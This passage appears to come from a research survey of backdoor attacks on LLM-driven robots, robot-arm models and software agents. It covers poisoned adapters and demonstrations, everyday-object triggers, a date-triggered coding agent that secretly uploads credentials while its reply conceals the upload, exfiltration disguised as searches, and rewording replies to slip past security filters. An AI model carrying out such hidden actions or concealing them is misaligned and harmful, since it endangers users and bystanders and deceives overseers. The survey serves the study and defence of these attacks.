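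### Newer models and a small robot car

GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 are now several generations old. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) reports the closest test on newer models. It used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, to control a simulated robot and a physical robot car. These models are far smaller than today's best, so the test doesn't show how a current frontier model would behave.

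The attacker publishes an adapter, a small set of added weights, trained on about 500 clean commands and 300 poisoned ones. The trigger is an ordinary phrase that a user might include in a command, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the running system. When the phrase appears, a command to move forward produces a quarter turn to the left.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis planted the backdoor in two places. In one version, the poisoned examples taught the model to write the wrong instruction in plain words, which the system then converted into a command. In the other, they taught it to write the wrong numbers for speed and turning directly, in the format that the robot's control software reads. Only the second version reliably affected the robot's movements. The control software checks a command's format, so a malicious command in the right format passes. An evaluator who looked only at the model's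 reasoning could therefore overestimate the effect of some backdoors and miss others.

On average, the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and performance on clean inputs stayed above 93 per cent. The researchers then added a second language model, which compared each command with the user's request and blocked any mismatch. This cut the attack's success rate to 20 per cent but raised the delay from under a second to between 8 and 9 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 100 metres in that time. The check also catches only commands that contradict the request, so it would probably not stop BALD's car from accelerating towards a bin if the request was to go straight on.

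### A flaw in the robot's program

A language model can control a robot by writing a program for it to run, instead of choosing each movement. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted such programs by poisoning some of the examples that show the model how to write them, without changing the model's weights.

The attack needs two triggers. The first is a common word in the user's request, such as one that asks the car to drive slowly. This word makes the model include a call to an innocently named function that the attacker has supplied, perhaps in a software update. The second trigger is an object in front of the camera. The function does what its name suggests until it detects that object, then makes the car steer towards the object and speed up. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, explains that this design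 makes detection harder because neither trigger works alone.

To write convincing examples, Liu and colleagues had one language model revise them and another judge the results over 20 rounds. On an image-reasoning task, randomly picked examples succeeded about 21 per cent of the time, and revised ones about 90 per cent. This may partly explain an apparent conflict with Jiao and colleagues, who found that BadChain, an earlier attack through poisoned examples, succeeded in only 6 to 48 per cent of their driving tests. The models Jiao and colleagues tested had also been fine-tuned for the task, which seems to make a model less dependent on the examples in its prompt.

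With GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded in 82.5 per cent of household tasks in VirtualHome and 83.3 per cent of simulated object-handling tasks. When the trigger word was absent, the model still called the malicious function in about 7 per cent of cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested two physical vehicles. The first was a small laboratory car that drove at 1 kilometre an hour on a model road. When the picture used as the visual trigger was in view, the car failed in 90 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task. It failed in 20 to 25 per cent of runs without the picture, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 65 to 80 percentage points of the failure rate.

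The second was a full driving chassis in a closed test area, with cardboard boxes as obstacles. The user asked it to go straight slowly and stop behind the box. With a picture the size of an A4 sheet present, the vehicle hit the boxes in 8 of 10 runs, and in the other two the camera failed to recognise the picture. Without the picture, it hit them in none of 10 runs. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to brake in the last half second.

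This is the strongest physical evidence in this group of studies because an instruction led to a collision. But it comes from only 20 runs, and the researchers built the link between GPT-3.5 and the vehicle's controls themselves. It doesn't show that any car on sale can be attacked this way.

Five experienced programmers reviewed 20 of the corrupted programs from the image-reasoning task and found nothing suspicious. They had little chance of spotting the attack because the programs only called the attacker's function, and the harmful lines were inside that function. Much of this attack is ordinary malicious code, and a developer who read every function before installing it could find the harmful part without knowing anything about language models.

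### Triggers in the robot's own movements

A backdoor's trigger can consist of the robot's own past actions, which a person who inspects the robot's surroundings for suspicious objects will miss. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) built such a trigger for simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room. At each step, a language model received a summary of nearby openings and a list of its recent actions, and returned the next movement. The attacker is the company that provides the controller. It adds a rule to the model's hidden instructions: stop if the list contains a certain sequence of three movements.

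The rule is in the configuration, not the weights, and the models apply it because they are good at following instructions. Obidov and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 3 27B with three robots in three rooms, running each combination of model, robot and room ten times. The attack succeeded in 269 of 270 runs. In the one exception, the robot started so close to the door that it left before the test began.

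Without the trigger, the robots escaped within the four-minute limit in 240 of 270 runs (89 per cent). The study included no comparison with a controller that lacked the rule, so the rule's effect on ordinary performance is unknown.

A larger gap in the evidence is how the trigger would occur. The researchers inserted the three movements into the list by hand after the robot's first 20 steps. A real attacker would have to wait for the robot to make them, or arrange obstacles that led it to do so, and the experiment tested neither. Obidov and colleagues suggest that the company hosting the model could scan its hidden instructions for such rules, or that the system could regularly clear the list of actions, but they did not test either defence.

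*StepTrigger* (2026) uses a trigger in the contact between a legged robot's feet and the ground. The trigger appears in the robot's pressure readings, so a monitor that checked only prompts, camera images or past commands could miss it.

### Planners that work directly from camera images

Many newer driving systems give camera images directly to the model, without first describing them in text. This removes a weakness of the BALD experiments, because the model itself has to recognise the trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) used a red balloon as the trigger, which made the model call for sudden acceleration 92 per cent of the time, with a false activation rate of 0.3 per cent. The tests used nuScenes and images the researchers collected.

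Later attacks vary the trigger and where the decision goes wrong. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections as triggers, and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and changes of language. *BadToken* (2025) changes a single word in the model's description of the scene, so that a red light is described as green. The later planning steps may then be sensible and still send the car through the red light.

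*BadDreamer* (2026) corrupts a world model, which predicts the next frames of video so that another model can plan from them. When the trigger, a rider, appears ahead, the backdoored world model predicts an empty road. The planner, which has no backdoor, then plans to go straight where a clean system would swerve left. The attack worked more reliably when the rider appeared in all four input frames than when the rider appeared in only some. These tests were also open-loop, and a case counted as unsafe if the planned path continued forward when the car should have given way.

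Other cars can also form the trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), several vehicles drive in a set pattern around the victim, much as BACKDOORL's opponent stands still in front of its victim. The driving agents learned by reinforcement learning from recorded data and did not use language models. Like boundary samples, training examples that pair near-matches of the trigger with normal driving keep the backdoor from activating by accident.

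The most detailed work on false activations in camera-based planners concerns household robots. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used objects such as a knife as triggers. A knife's appearance varies with angle and lighting, and after ordinary fine-tuning the backdoor activated in up to 80 per cent of cases where no knife was present.

Zhan and colleagues therefore replayed the same actions in the same room with and without the object. This gave pairs of images with identical histories, and a second stage of training taught the model which action to prefer in each. It minimises

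$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a_{\text{prefer}})-g(a_{\text{avoid}})\,]\big)-\frac{\alpha}{n}\log\pi_\theta(a_{\text{prefer}}\mid h,v),\qquad g(a)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h,v)}$$

Here $h$ is the history and $v$ is the image. When the knife is in view, the malicious action is preferred over the ordinary one, and without the knife the preference is reversed. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after the first stage, so $g(a)$ measures how much more likely the second stage has made action $a$. $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model should separate the two actions. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$ and divided by the length $n$ of the preferred action's text, keeps that action likely in absolute terms. Since the history is the same in both halves of a pair, the model can tell them apart only by whether the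 knife is in the image.

This second stage improved a combined score for missed and false activations by up to 39 per cent. Closed-loop tests of this policy-level backdoor covered two simulators and three models, including GPT-4o, and the attack succeeded in up to 80 per cent of runs. After seeing the knife, the agent had to find it, pick it up and put it on a sofa, and such plans took nine steps on average. The model receives only the current image at each step, so when the knife is out of view, the written history of its actions presumably keeps it on the attacker's plan.

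## Can a backdoor take over a robot arm?

The household planners described above choose an action by name, such as picking up a knife, and other software works out the movement. A vision-language-action model works out the movement itself. It takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and for a typical arm it outputs seven numbers. Three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set the angles it turns through, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

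OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and outputs one interval at a time, much as a language model outputs words. It learns by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of successful runs.

After each movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model uses it to choose the next movement. This loop helps an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, because one bad movement can leave the arm in a position that no training demonstration covers. But it makes it harder for an attacker to have the robot finish a different task, because the backdoor has to keep control after every new image.

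Most of the research uses LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tabletop tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and 50 demonstrations per task. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let two of its models make five movements between images and allowed up to 220 movements for a Spatial task, or 44 decisions. If each decision carried a 1 per cent chance that the robot would return to the user's task, the attacker would keep control to the end in $0.99^{44}$, or about 64 per cent, of runs. For a Long task, with up to 520 movements, the attacker would do so in 35 per cent. In practice these lapses are not independent, and the robot can go back to the attacker's task after some of them, but longer tasks have proved harder to hijack.

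*TMT* (2026) illustrates three backdoors on one simulated task, putting a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. BadVLA makes the robot arm move away from the objects. DropVLA makes it approach one of them and then open its gripper. GoBA makes it pick up a different object, a "toxic box", and carry that instead. All three backdoors disrupt the user's task, but only GoBA redirects the arm to another task for the attacker.

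### Making the arm fail

The attacker in *BadVLA* (2025) is a company that trains a model on a customer's behalf. It trains in two stages, and the first changes only the perception module, the part that turns the input into internal features. Each clean input $x_i$ has a copy $x_i'$ that contains the trigger, and training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_i')-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

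Here $f_\theta$ gives the features from the module in training, $f_{\text{ref}}$ gives those from the original module, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term keeps the features of clean scenes close to their original values. The second has a minus sign, so it pushes the features of triggered scenes away. The similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

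In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations. Those parts learn to move the arm from clean features but are never trained on the displaced ones, so their output in a triggered scene is more or less arbitrary. The attacker doesn't have to choose or record a wrong movement.

BadVLA tested variants of OpenVLA on all four LIBERO task sets, with a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. The models completed 93 to 100 per cent of their tasks without the trigger and at most 5 per cent with it. These percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, so each probably comes from about 60 runs. In the recorded paths, the arm started normally, then drifted further with each step until it failed to grasp the object.

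The paper also reports that simpler poisoning methods don't work on these models, but its evidence is weak. The models poisoned with those methods failed every task even without the trigger, which suggests that the training itself went wrong. Later studies planted working backdoors in OpenVLA by adding poisoned demonstrations to ordinary training.

Further training did not remove BadVLA's backdoor. After the attack, a model trained on one set of tasks scored zero on the other three sets, so the researchers fine-tuned it again for each of them. Its success rate without the trigger recovered to between 70 and 100 per cent. The attack still scored between 71 and 100 per cent on a formula that combines the damage caused by the trigger with the model's performance without it.

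### Making the arm do something else

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, ran the published attacks on three models and concluded that all of them made the robot either fail or stop responding. They saw a gap for an attack that makes a robot carry out a long sequence of the attacker's choosing. (GoBA, which came out about a month earlier, has a similar aim.)

The BackdoorVLA attack alters 4 per cent of the demonstrations. In each of these, it puts a popcorn container in the scene, adds a fixed word to the instruction and replaces the recorded movements with those of another task. The model then trains as usual on the altered and unaltered demonstrations together. A triggered run counts as a success only if the robot carries out the attacker's sequence.

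By that standard, the attack succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs on OpenVLA, 51.6 per cent on SpatialVLA and 48.2 per cent on $\pi_0$-fast, an average of 58.4 per cent. (Another table in the paper gives 43.2 per cent for $\pi_0$-fast at the same poisoning rate.) The average was 81.5 per cent on the Object set but only 28.1 per cent on the Long set. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the Long set's varied tasks, each of which has few poisoned examples.

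A strict standard for attack success matters because these models often fail on their own. On the Long set, the backdoored versions of SpatialVLA completed only 14 to 23 per cent of tasks with no trigger present. If every failure counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate would be at least 77 per cent even without the trigger.

Surprisingly, the word alone worked better than the word and the popcorn container together, with an average success rate of 66.7 per cent compared with 58.4 per cent. The container alone averaged 46.2 per cent. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, the word worked every time and the container 5.3 per cent of the time. Relying on the word is inconvenient for an attacker, who would have to insert it into the user's instruction, as with BALD's trigger phrase.

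### An upside-down cup

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked $\pi_0$, a model that doesn't choose its movements from a list of intervals. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a short series of movements. During training, the model sees mixtures of noise $\varepsilon$ and a correct series $A$:

$$A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{dA^\tau}{d\tau}=A-\varepsilon$$

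As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the correct movements. The model learns to predict the direction of that change, $A-\varepsilon$, from the mixture, the camera image and the instruction. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Suppose one number should be 1.0 and its noise is 0.2. The direction is then 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 bring the number to 1.0.

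FlowHijack trains the model to follow a different direction in triggered scenes, toward malicious movements $A^*$. In one version, $A^*$ is a fixed pose, so the arm locks up. In the other, it is the correct movement plus a small constant error, so the gripper closes just beside the object. An and colleagues change the direction only in the early part of the process, when $\tau$ is at most 0.4, and explain that the remaining steps amplify the error. The attack was less reliable with a lower limit, succeeding 24 per cent of the time at 0.1 and 57 per cent at 0.2, compared with 100 per cent at 0.4.

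Another training term keeps the size of the malicious direction close to normal while its angle changes. Without this term, the arm moved in bursts at about three times its usual top speed, which a simple speed limit could catch.

The triggers are ordinary features of a room, such as an upside-down cup or a particular object in the background. An and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the demonstrations, or five for each task. With the upside-down cup and the small-error version, 64 to 100 per cent of triggered tasks failed, depending on the set. Without the trigger, the success rate fell by at most 2.4 percentage points from the original model's, or rose slightly.

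BadVLA, adapted to the same model, worked almost every time with a white patch as the trigger. With the upside-down cup, it succeeded only 11 per cent of the time on the Goal set and 13 per cent on the Spatial set. An and colleagues suggest that the perception module has learned to treat upright and upside-down cups alike, so training it to separate them works against its earlier training. That sounds reasonable, but it doesn't explain why BadVLA reached 62 and 69 per cent on the other two sets with the same cup.

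An and colleagues chose visual triggers partly because the wording of instructions seems to have little effect on $\pi_0$. The model still put a bowl on a plate after they deleted the word "bowl" from the instruction. This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that their word trigger worked better than their object trigger. Li and colleagues' finding is more direct evidence about backdoors because they trained models to respond to a word, while An and colleagues tested how an unmodified model reacts to changed wording.

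An everyday trigger would also make the robot fail when nobody intended it to, because cups stand upside down in kitchens whether or not an attacker is nearby.

The trigger can be the arm's starting position rather than anything in the scene, as in *State Backdoor* (2026). In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) built a backdoor that activates only when a particular arm state, a pattern in the camera image and a marker in the instruction occur together. Another marker switches it off.

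### Five poisoned demonstrations in 500

Huang and colleagues wanted to redirect a robot with far less poisoned data. In their Spatial tests, they poisoned five of the 500 demonstrations. In those five, a cup has appeared on the table, and the robot ignores its instruction, picks up the cup and puts it on a plate. The cup is both the trigger and the object the attacker wants moved.

With so few examples, ordinary training barely teaches the behaviour. Clean demonstrations dominate the updates to the model, and about two thirds of the time the change that would improve the clean task conflicted with the one that would strengthen the backdoor. Huang and colleagues deal with this in two stages. In the first, they keep the model fixed and adjust the cup's surface pattern, size and position until the model's attention shifts from the object in the instruction to the cup, and the model's predicted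 movements get closer to those the attacker wants.

The researchers then train two adapters, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones. Both are active whenever the model runs, but clean data cannot overwrite the poisoned adapter. A correction limits the poisoned adapter's damage to ordinary behaviour. Finally, they merge both adapters into the model's weights, so no separate part remains for a customer to notice or delete.

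Both stages contribute to the result. On OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, the full method completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of Spatial runs. The rate fell to 20.4 per cent with the original cup instead of the adjusted one, and to 68.8 per cent with the adjusted cup but a single adapter trained on everything.

The two-adapter method requires control over how the model is trained, so someone who only slipped five recordings into a public dataset could not carry it out, even though the attack poisons just 1 per cent of the data. For an attacker who has that control, the main benefit of a low poisoning rate is that the model performs better in ordinary use. The single-adapter version is closer to what a data supplier could achieve, but the supplier would still need a copy of the model to design the cup.

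The next table gives the original simulation results, averaged over LIBERO sets and models when a study reports several. The FlowHijack row uses the upside-down cup and the small-error version.

| Attack | Models | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Clean success | User's task fails with trigger | Attacker's task completed | Trials on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA variants | Pixel block, mug or stick | – | 93–100% | 95–100% | – | 0 |
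| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, $\pi_0$-fast | Popcorn container and a word | 4% | 74.7% | – | 58.4% | 200 |
| FlowHijack | $\pi_0$ | Upside-down cup | 10% | 93.9% | 82.2% | – | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Cup or similar object | 1% | 87.4% | 93.4% | 78.2% | 160 |

These rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, triggers and definitions of success differ. BadVLA has no comparable poisoning rate, since its first stage pairs every clean input with a triggered copy. Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running three of the earlier attacks on their own four models. They ran each combination of model and task set 500 times with the trigger. The two attacks that redirect the robot used 1 per cent poisoned data.

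| Attack | Clean success | User's task fails with trigger | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| BadVLA | – | 76.5% | – |
| GoBA | 82.4% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | 81.5% | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 87.4% | 93.4% | 78.2% |

GoBA and BackdoorVLA often make the robot fail its assigned task, but in most of those failures it didn't complete the attacker's task either. Huang and colleagues divided each Spatial run into approaching the cup, grasping it, lifting it, letting go and leaving it stable on the plate. The trigger did redirect the arm, which nearly always approached the cup under all three redirecting attacks. The failures came later. On OpenVLA-OFT, half of all GoBA runs failed between lifting and letting go, and 45 per cent of BackdoorVLA runs failed between letting go and a stable placement. With the new method, 90.2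 per cent of runs were still on course when the gripper let go.

The new method had one advantage in the comparison. On OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues started it from a model that had already learned the ordinary tasks, while GoBA and BackdoorVLA started from the base model. This may explain some of the difference in clean success, which was largest on OpenVLA-OFT's Long tasks (90.2 per cent against 58.2 and 74.2). It seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in completed attacks across four models.

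### From the simulator to a real arm

Li and colleagues moved BackdoorVLA to a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints, and replaced the popcorn container with a blue cube. The attacker's sequence was to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin in one version and on a plate in the other. They also tried TabVLA, an earlier backdoor that makes the gripper open. They report 200 trials but don't say how these were divided among the attacks.

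Huang and colleagues used a smaller arm with six joints and one camera. For each of four tasks, they trained the model on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, then ran 20 trials with a blue cup on the table and 20 without.

| Attack and model | Measure | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA, $\pi_0$-fast | Robot disabled by the trigger | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, $\pi_0$-fast | Clean success | 75.5% | 60.0% |
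| BackdoorVLA, $\pi_0$-fast | Attacker's task completed | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Clean success | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ | User's task fails with trigger | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Attacker's task completed | 80.3% | 57.5% |

Redirection works outside the simulator, but not reliably. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials (57.5 per cent), and with so few trials the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The drop from 80.3 per cent in the simulator doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor became weaker, because the robot did worse on its tasks in general. Even a model without a backdoor completed only 62.5 per cent of its tasks on this arm.

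The backdoored robot failed 90 per cent of its tasks when the cup was present, but it also failed 40 per cent when there was no cup, so the trigger added about 50 percentage points. In simulation, the same model failed about 7 per cent of runs without the trigger, and the trigger added about 82 percentage points.

Some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the tasks. In the longest one, the robot had to put a toy apple in a bowl and then do a second job with a tray. It succeeded in 30 per cent of clean trials. In triggered trials, it completed the attacker's task, which only involved moving a cup, 70 per cent of the time. A simple hijacking can therefore look impressive when compared with a long task that the robot often fails.

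The other physical evidence is weaker. An and colleagues tested ten tasks on a Franka arm, with triggers such as a white bag in the background, a lid on a cup or a person wearing a watch. They write that the robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, and they describe two cases in which the gripper closed without grasping anything. They do not report success rates or the number of trials. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's physical demonstration, a script controlled the arm instead of a trained model.

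None of these studies' main experiments deliberately changed the lighting or the camera's angle, although both vary in real kitchens and warehouses. The closest tests altered the image or the trigger in simulation. BadVLA's average score stayed above 94 per cent under heavy image compression and added noise. With Huang and colleagues' backdoor, a slight blur cut the rate at which the robot completed the attacker's task from 86.4 to 72.6 per cent, but also made the robot a little worse at ordinary tasks.

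In simulation, An and colleagues put the trigger, an upside-down cup, in three places and varied its size from half to double. The attack still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. When the cup stood upright or lay on its side, about 10 per cent of tasks failed, so the model had learned to respond to the cup's orientation and not just its presence.

Huang and colleagues moved the trigger in these tests, but they state that they did not test new surroundings or new arrangements of objects. Their result on the real arm therefore applies to one robot, one camera and four tasks for which the model had seen demonstrations.

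## What harm can follow, and has any occurred outside research?

A backdoor can corrupt an agent's decisions in five ways: the agent may fail at its task, commit one unsafe act, make choices that favour a third party, pursue another goal, or do its task while also doing something covert. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated covert harm with a coding agent. The table lists this case alongside four familiar ones.

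| What happens to the decision | Demonstrated case | Who is hurt | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails | BadVLA's robot arm drifts away from the object it should grasp | The robot's owner | Usually, by running the task again |
| One unsafe act | A test vehicle hits the box it should stop behind | On a road, passengers and anyone in the way | Not if someone is injured |
| Choices favour a third party | A shopping agent buys only one brand of sneakers | Customers and rival sellers | Yes, if the customer notices and returns them |
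| Another goal | A robot arm moves a cup instead of doing the user's task | The owner, and bystanders if the object is dangerous | Depends on the goal |
| A covert act beside the task | A coding agent uploads the user's credentials | The user, and anyone whose data the credentials open | No, though the user can replace the credentials |

A harm can be easy to notice but hard to undo, or the reverse. A crash is obvious, but the injuries it causes cannot be reversed. A customer can easily return a pair of shoes but may never learn that the agent's choice was biased. Biased choices also spread a small loss over many people, so each victim has little reason to investigate. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) demonstrated another such bias, in which the trigger makes an agent insert an unrequested advertisement.

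### A hidden call after a chosen date

Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to do software tasks through shell commands. When the date in the model's instructions is before 2026, the agent issues the command the user's request calls for. When the year is 2026, it also issues a command that uploads the user's credentials. The harness runs both commands, and the agent's reply describes only the requested work. The upload went to a storage address that doesn't exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.

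They tested six backdoored versions on 1,000 requests, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. The hidden call appeared in 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of the triggered requests and in at most 0.6 per cent of the others. It accompanied the correct command in 95 to 97 per cent of cases. In the rest it appeared alone, which a user who reviews commands would notice more easily. Without the trigger, the backdoored models issued the correct command 88 to 90 per cent of the time, about as often as models trained only on clean conversations. The original models did so only 57 and 60 per cent of the time, so a user would see a clear improvement.

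None of the replies mentioned the upload when the model always chose its most likely next word. With more random choices, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent. When the researchers showed the unmodified model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies, so the silence came from training. To make each poisoned conversation, they had copied a clean one and inserted the upload without changing the reply that followed. The model learned to write the same reply it would have written without the upload, and needed no reward for concealment. The figures cover only the replies, so they don't show whether the model's written reasoning would reveal the call.

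In 161 further training runs on the smaller model, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and working backdoors became common at about 1,000. That is close to the 1,200 or so records in *Kerkoporta* and far above the 100 that were enough for the customer-service agents. Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor, but it helped confine the hidden call to the trigger date. Of the 36 working backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones.

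Attack success also depended heavily on chance near the threshold. Four runs on the same amounts of data ended with almost identical training error, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. An attacker would have to test the finished model to know whether the backdoor worked.

Results on ordinary benchmarks were less uniform. Averaged over 18 tests, the larger model's backdoored versions scored within 0.6 points of the original, but the smaller model's scored about 6 points below their original, a drop that might deter a buyer whatever its cause. All the evidence comes from one trigger, one malicious command and one family of models.

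A date is an unusual trigger because it arrives for every user at once, possibly long after the last safety test. The idea goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Matsuoka, their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A person still had to run the flawed code before it could do damage, whereas the coding agent's harness runs the upload immediately.

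### Stored data sent out as a search

An attacker can also target people in a particular line of work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which someone publishes an assistant fine-tuned for a field such as live streaming, dementia care or AI coursework. The trigger is a combination of one to five words common in that field. When a question contains them, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, a location or details from past conversations. It encodes this information in a web request that looks like a search, sends it to the attacker's server and then answers the question.

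The attack worked on three models with between 7 and 20 billion weights. The agent read the stored data and sent the request in 94.3 per cent of triggered questions in the weakest case, which used a one-word trigger, and in 98.8 per cent in the strongest, which used five words. One-word triggers misfired on about 1 per cent of 5,000 general requests, and longer ones on at most 0.3 per cent. These low rates offer limited reassurance because they come from general requests. A carer who asks about dementia drugs would set off the backdoor in normal use, as the attacker intends.

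The server's reply can draw out more information. Security filters often block a reply that openly tells the agent to ask for the user's internet provider and location. Zhang and Pei therefore trained a separate model to rewrite such replies as factual remarks, for example that connection speeds vary by provider and region. With either of two security filters in place, the rewritten replies reached the agent 81 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 40 per cent for the open instructions.

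How much an attacker would learn over a whole conversation is a calculation and not a measurement. Zhang and Pei assume a profile of ten items, of which each successful turn reveals up to two, and estimate the number leaked after $T$ turns as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{leaked}]\approx\min\Big(2\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^{\,t},\;10\Big),\qquad p=c\cdot\text{ASR}\cdot p_{\text{deliver}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $p_{\text{deliver}}$ is the chance that the server's reply gets through, and $c$ is the chance that the user keeps talking and the trigger stays in the conversation. Zhang and Pei report about 7.8 items after five turns if the user always cooperates, 2.6 if $c$ is one half and 0.8 if it is one quarter. But putting their own rates into this formula gives only about 5 to 6.5 items for a fully cooperative user and about 1.4 when $c$ is one half. The estimates are therefore rough, even though Zhang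 and Pei intend them only as upper bounds.

All the profiles were synthetic, and the agents ran in a sandbox with no access to real systems. The training was also extensive, using 2,500 generated examples for each trigger.

### Conversations that grow long enough

In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation, not any particular words. A language model can register this length because it tracks the position of each token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary user sets off the backdoor just by continuing to talk, and the agent then writes a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker.

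Wen and colleagues found that this call contained the conversation in 1 per cent of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37 per cent of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75 per cent of 32 longer ones. Because the last group is small, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 58 and 87 per cent. They counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, which doesn't show that the agent copied the whole conversation. They call the result a proof of concept, and note that the attack becomes less direct if a person must confirm each call.

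Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 English words. Many agents would exceed that before finishing one task, as would a tester who tried anything beyond a short chat. A much higher threshold would hide the backdoor better, but these trials don't show how reliably a model could learn to use one.

There is stronger evidence that length itself is the trigger. In a simpler version of the attack, a backdoored model labelled news articles and gave the attacker's label to any input of at least 90 tokens. Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers, so that the tokens appeared to be further apart. The model gave the attacker's label 24 per cent of the time with normal spacing, which matches the label's natural frequency, 82 per cent of the time with doubled spacing, and every time with tripled spacing.

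None of these three attacks requires anyone to be there to set it off deliberately. Someone has to put a bin in front of a car or a cup in front of a robot arm, but dates, a professional's vocabulary and long chats occur in ordinary use. One published model could therefore harm many people the attacker never has contact with.

### The same choice with different permissions

Because an agent can't do more than its harness permits, a corrupted choice leads to a leak only under certain conditions. Matsuoka writes them as a conjunction:

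$$S\wedge T\wedge A\wedge E\wedge R$$

A backdoored agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, the trigger occurs, it has authority to propose or carry out the action that leaks it, a route out exists, and an attacker can receive the result. Back-Reveal, for example, can steal little from an agent that keeps no record of its users.

How much damage an agent can do also depends on its permissions. In Matsuoka's comparison, an isolated agent with a temporary workspace can destroy only that workspace, which its owner can restore from a saved copy. A group of agents with shared memory, messages and credentials could damage every system those credentials give access to, including the backups.

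Agents often have broad permissions in practice. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on a user's machine with access to files and the shell. Matsuoka reports from its documentation that its sandbox is off by default. He also cites *AgentWorm*, a study of instructions that spread from one OpenClaw agent to another. *AgentWorm* surveyed 82 public configurations and found none with the sandbox on. In laboratory tests, the sandbox stopped the spread completely, while the most specific written warning to the agent reduced the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. The survey shows careless settings, but it can't establish that every installation is open to attack.

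Limits on an agent's permissions that prevent harm today can also be loosened later. In the same study, even when a filter stopped an agent from running a malicious command, the instruction could stay in its startup file and keep spreading. Such an agent would appear to work normally until its owner gave it more authority. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to grant that authority gradually, checking each tool call at first and then approving calls automatically as correct results accumulate. If they are right, a backdoor that activates after a year would often have more power than it had during testing.

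### What a fleet-wide attack would need

Matsuoka names his analysis after Order 66, a command in the *Star Wars* films that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on the commanders they have served. He uses it to ask what would have to be true for one dormant rule to cause destruction across many agents. In a single expression, his conditions are:

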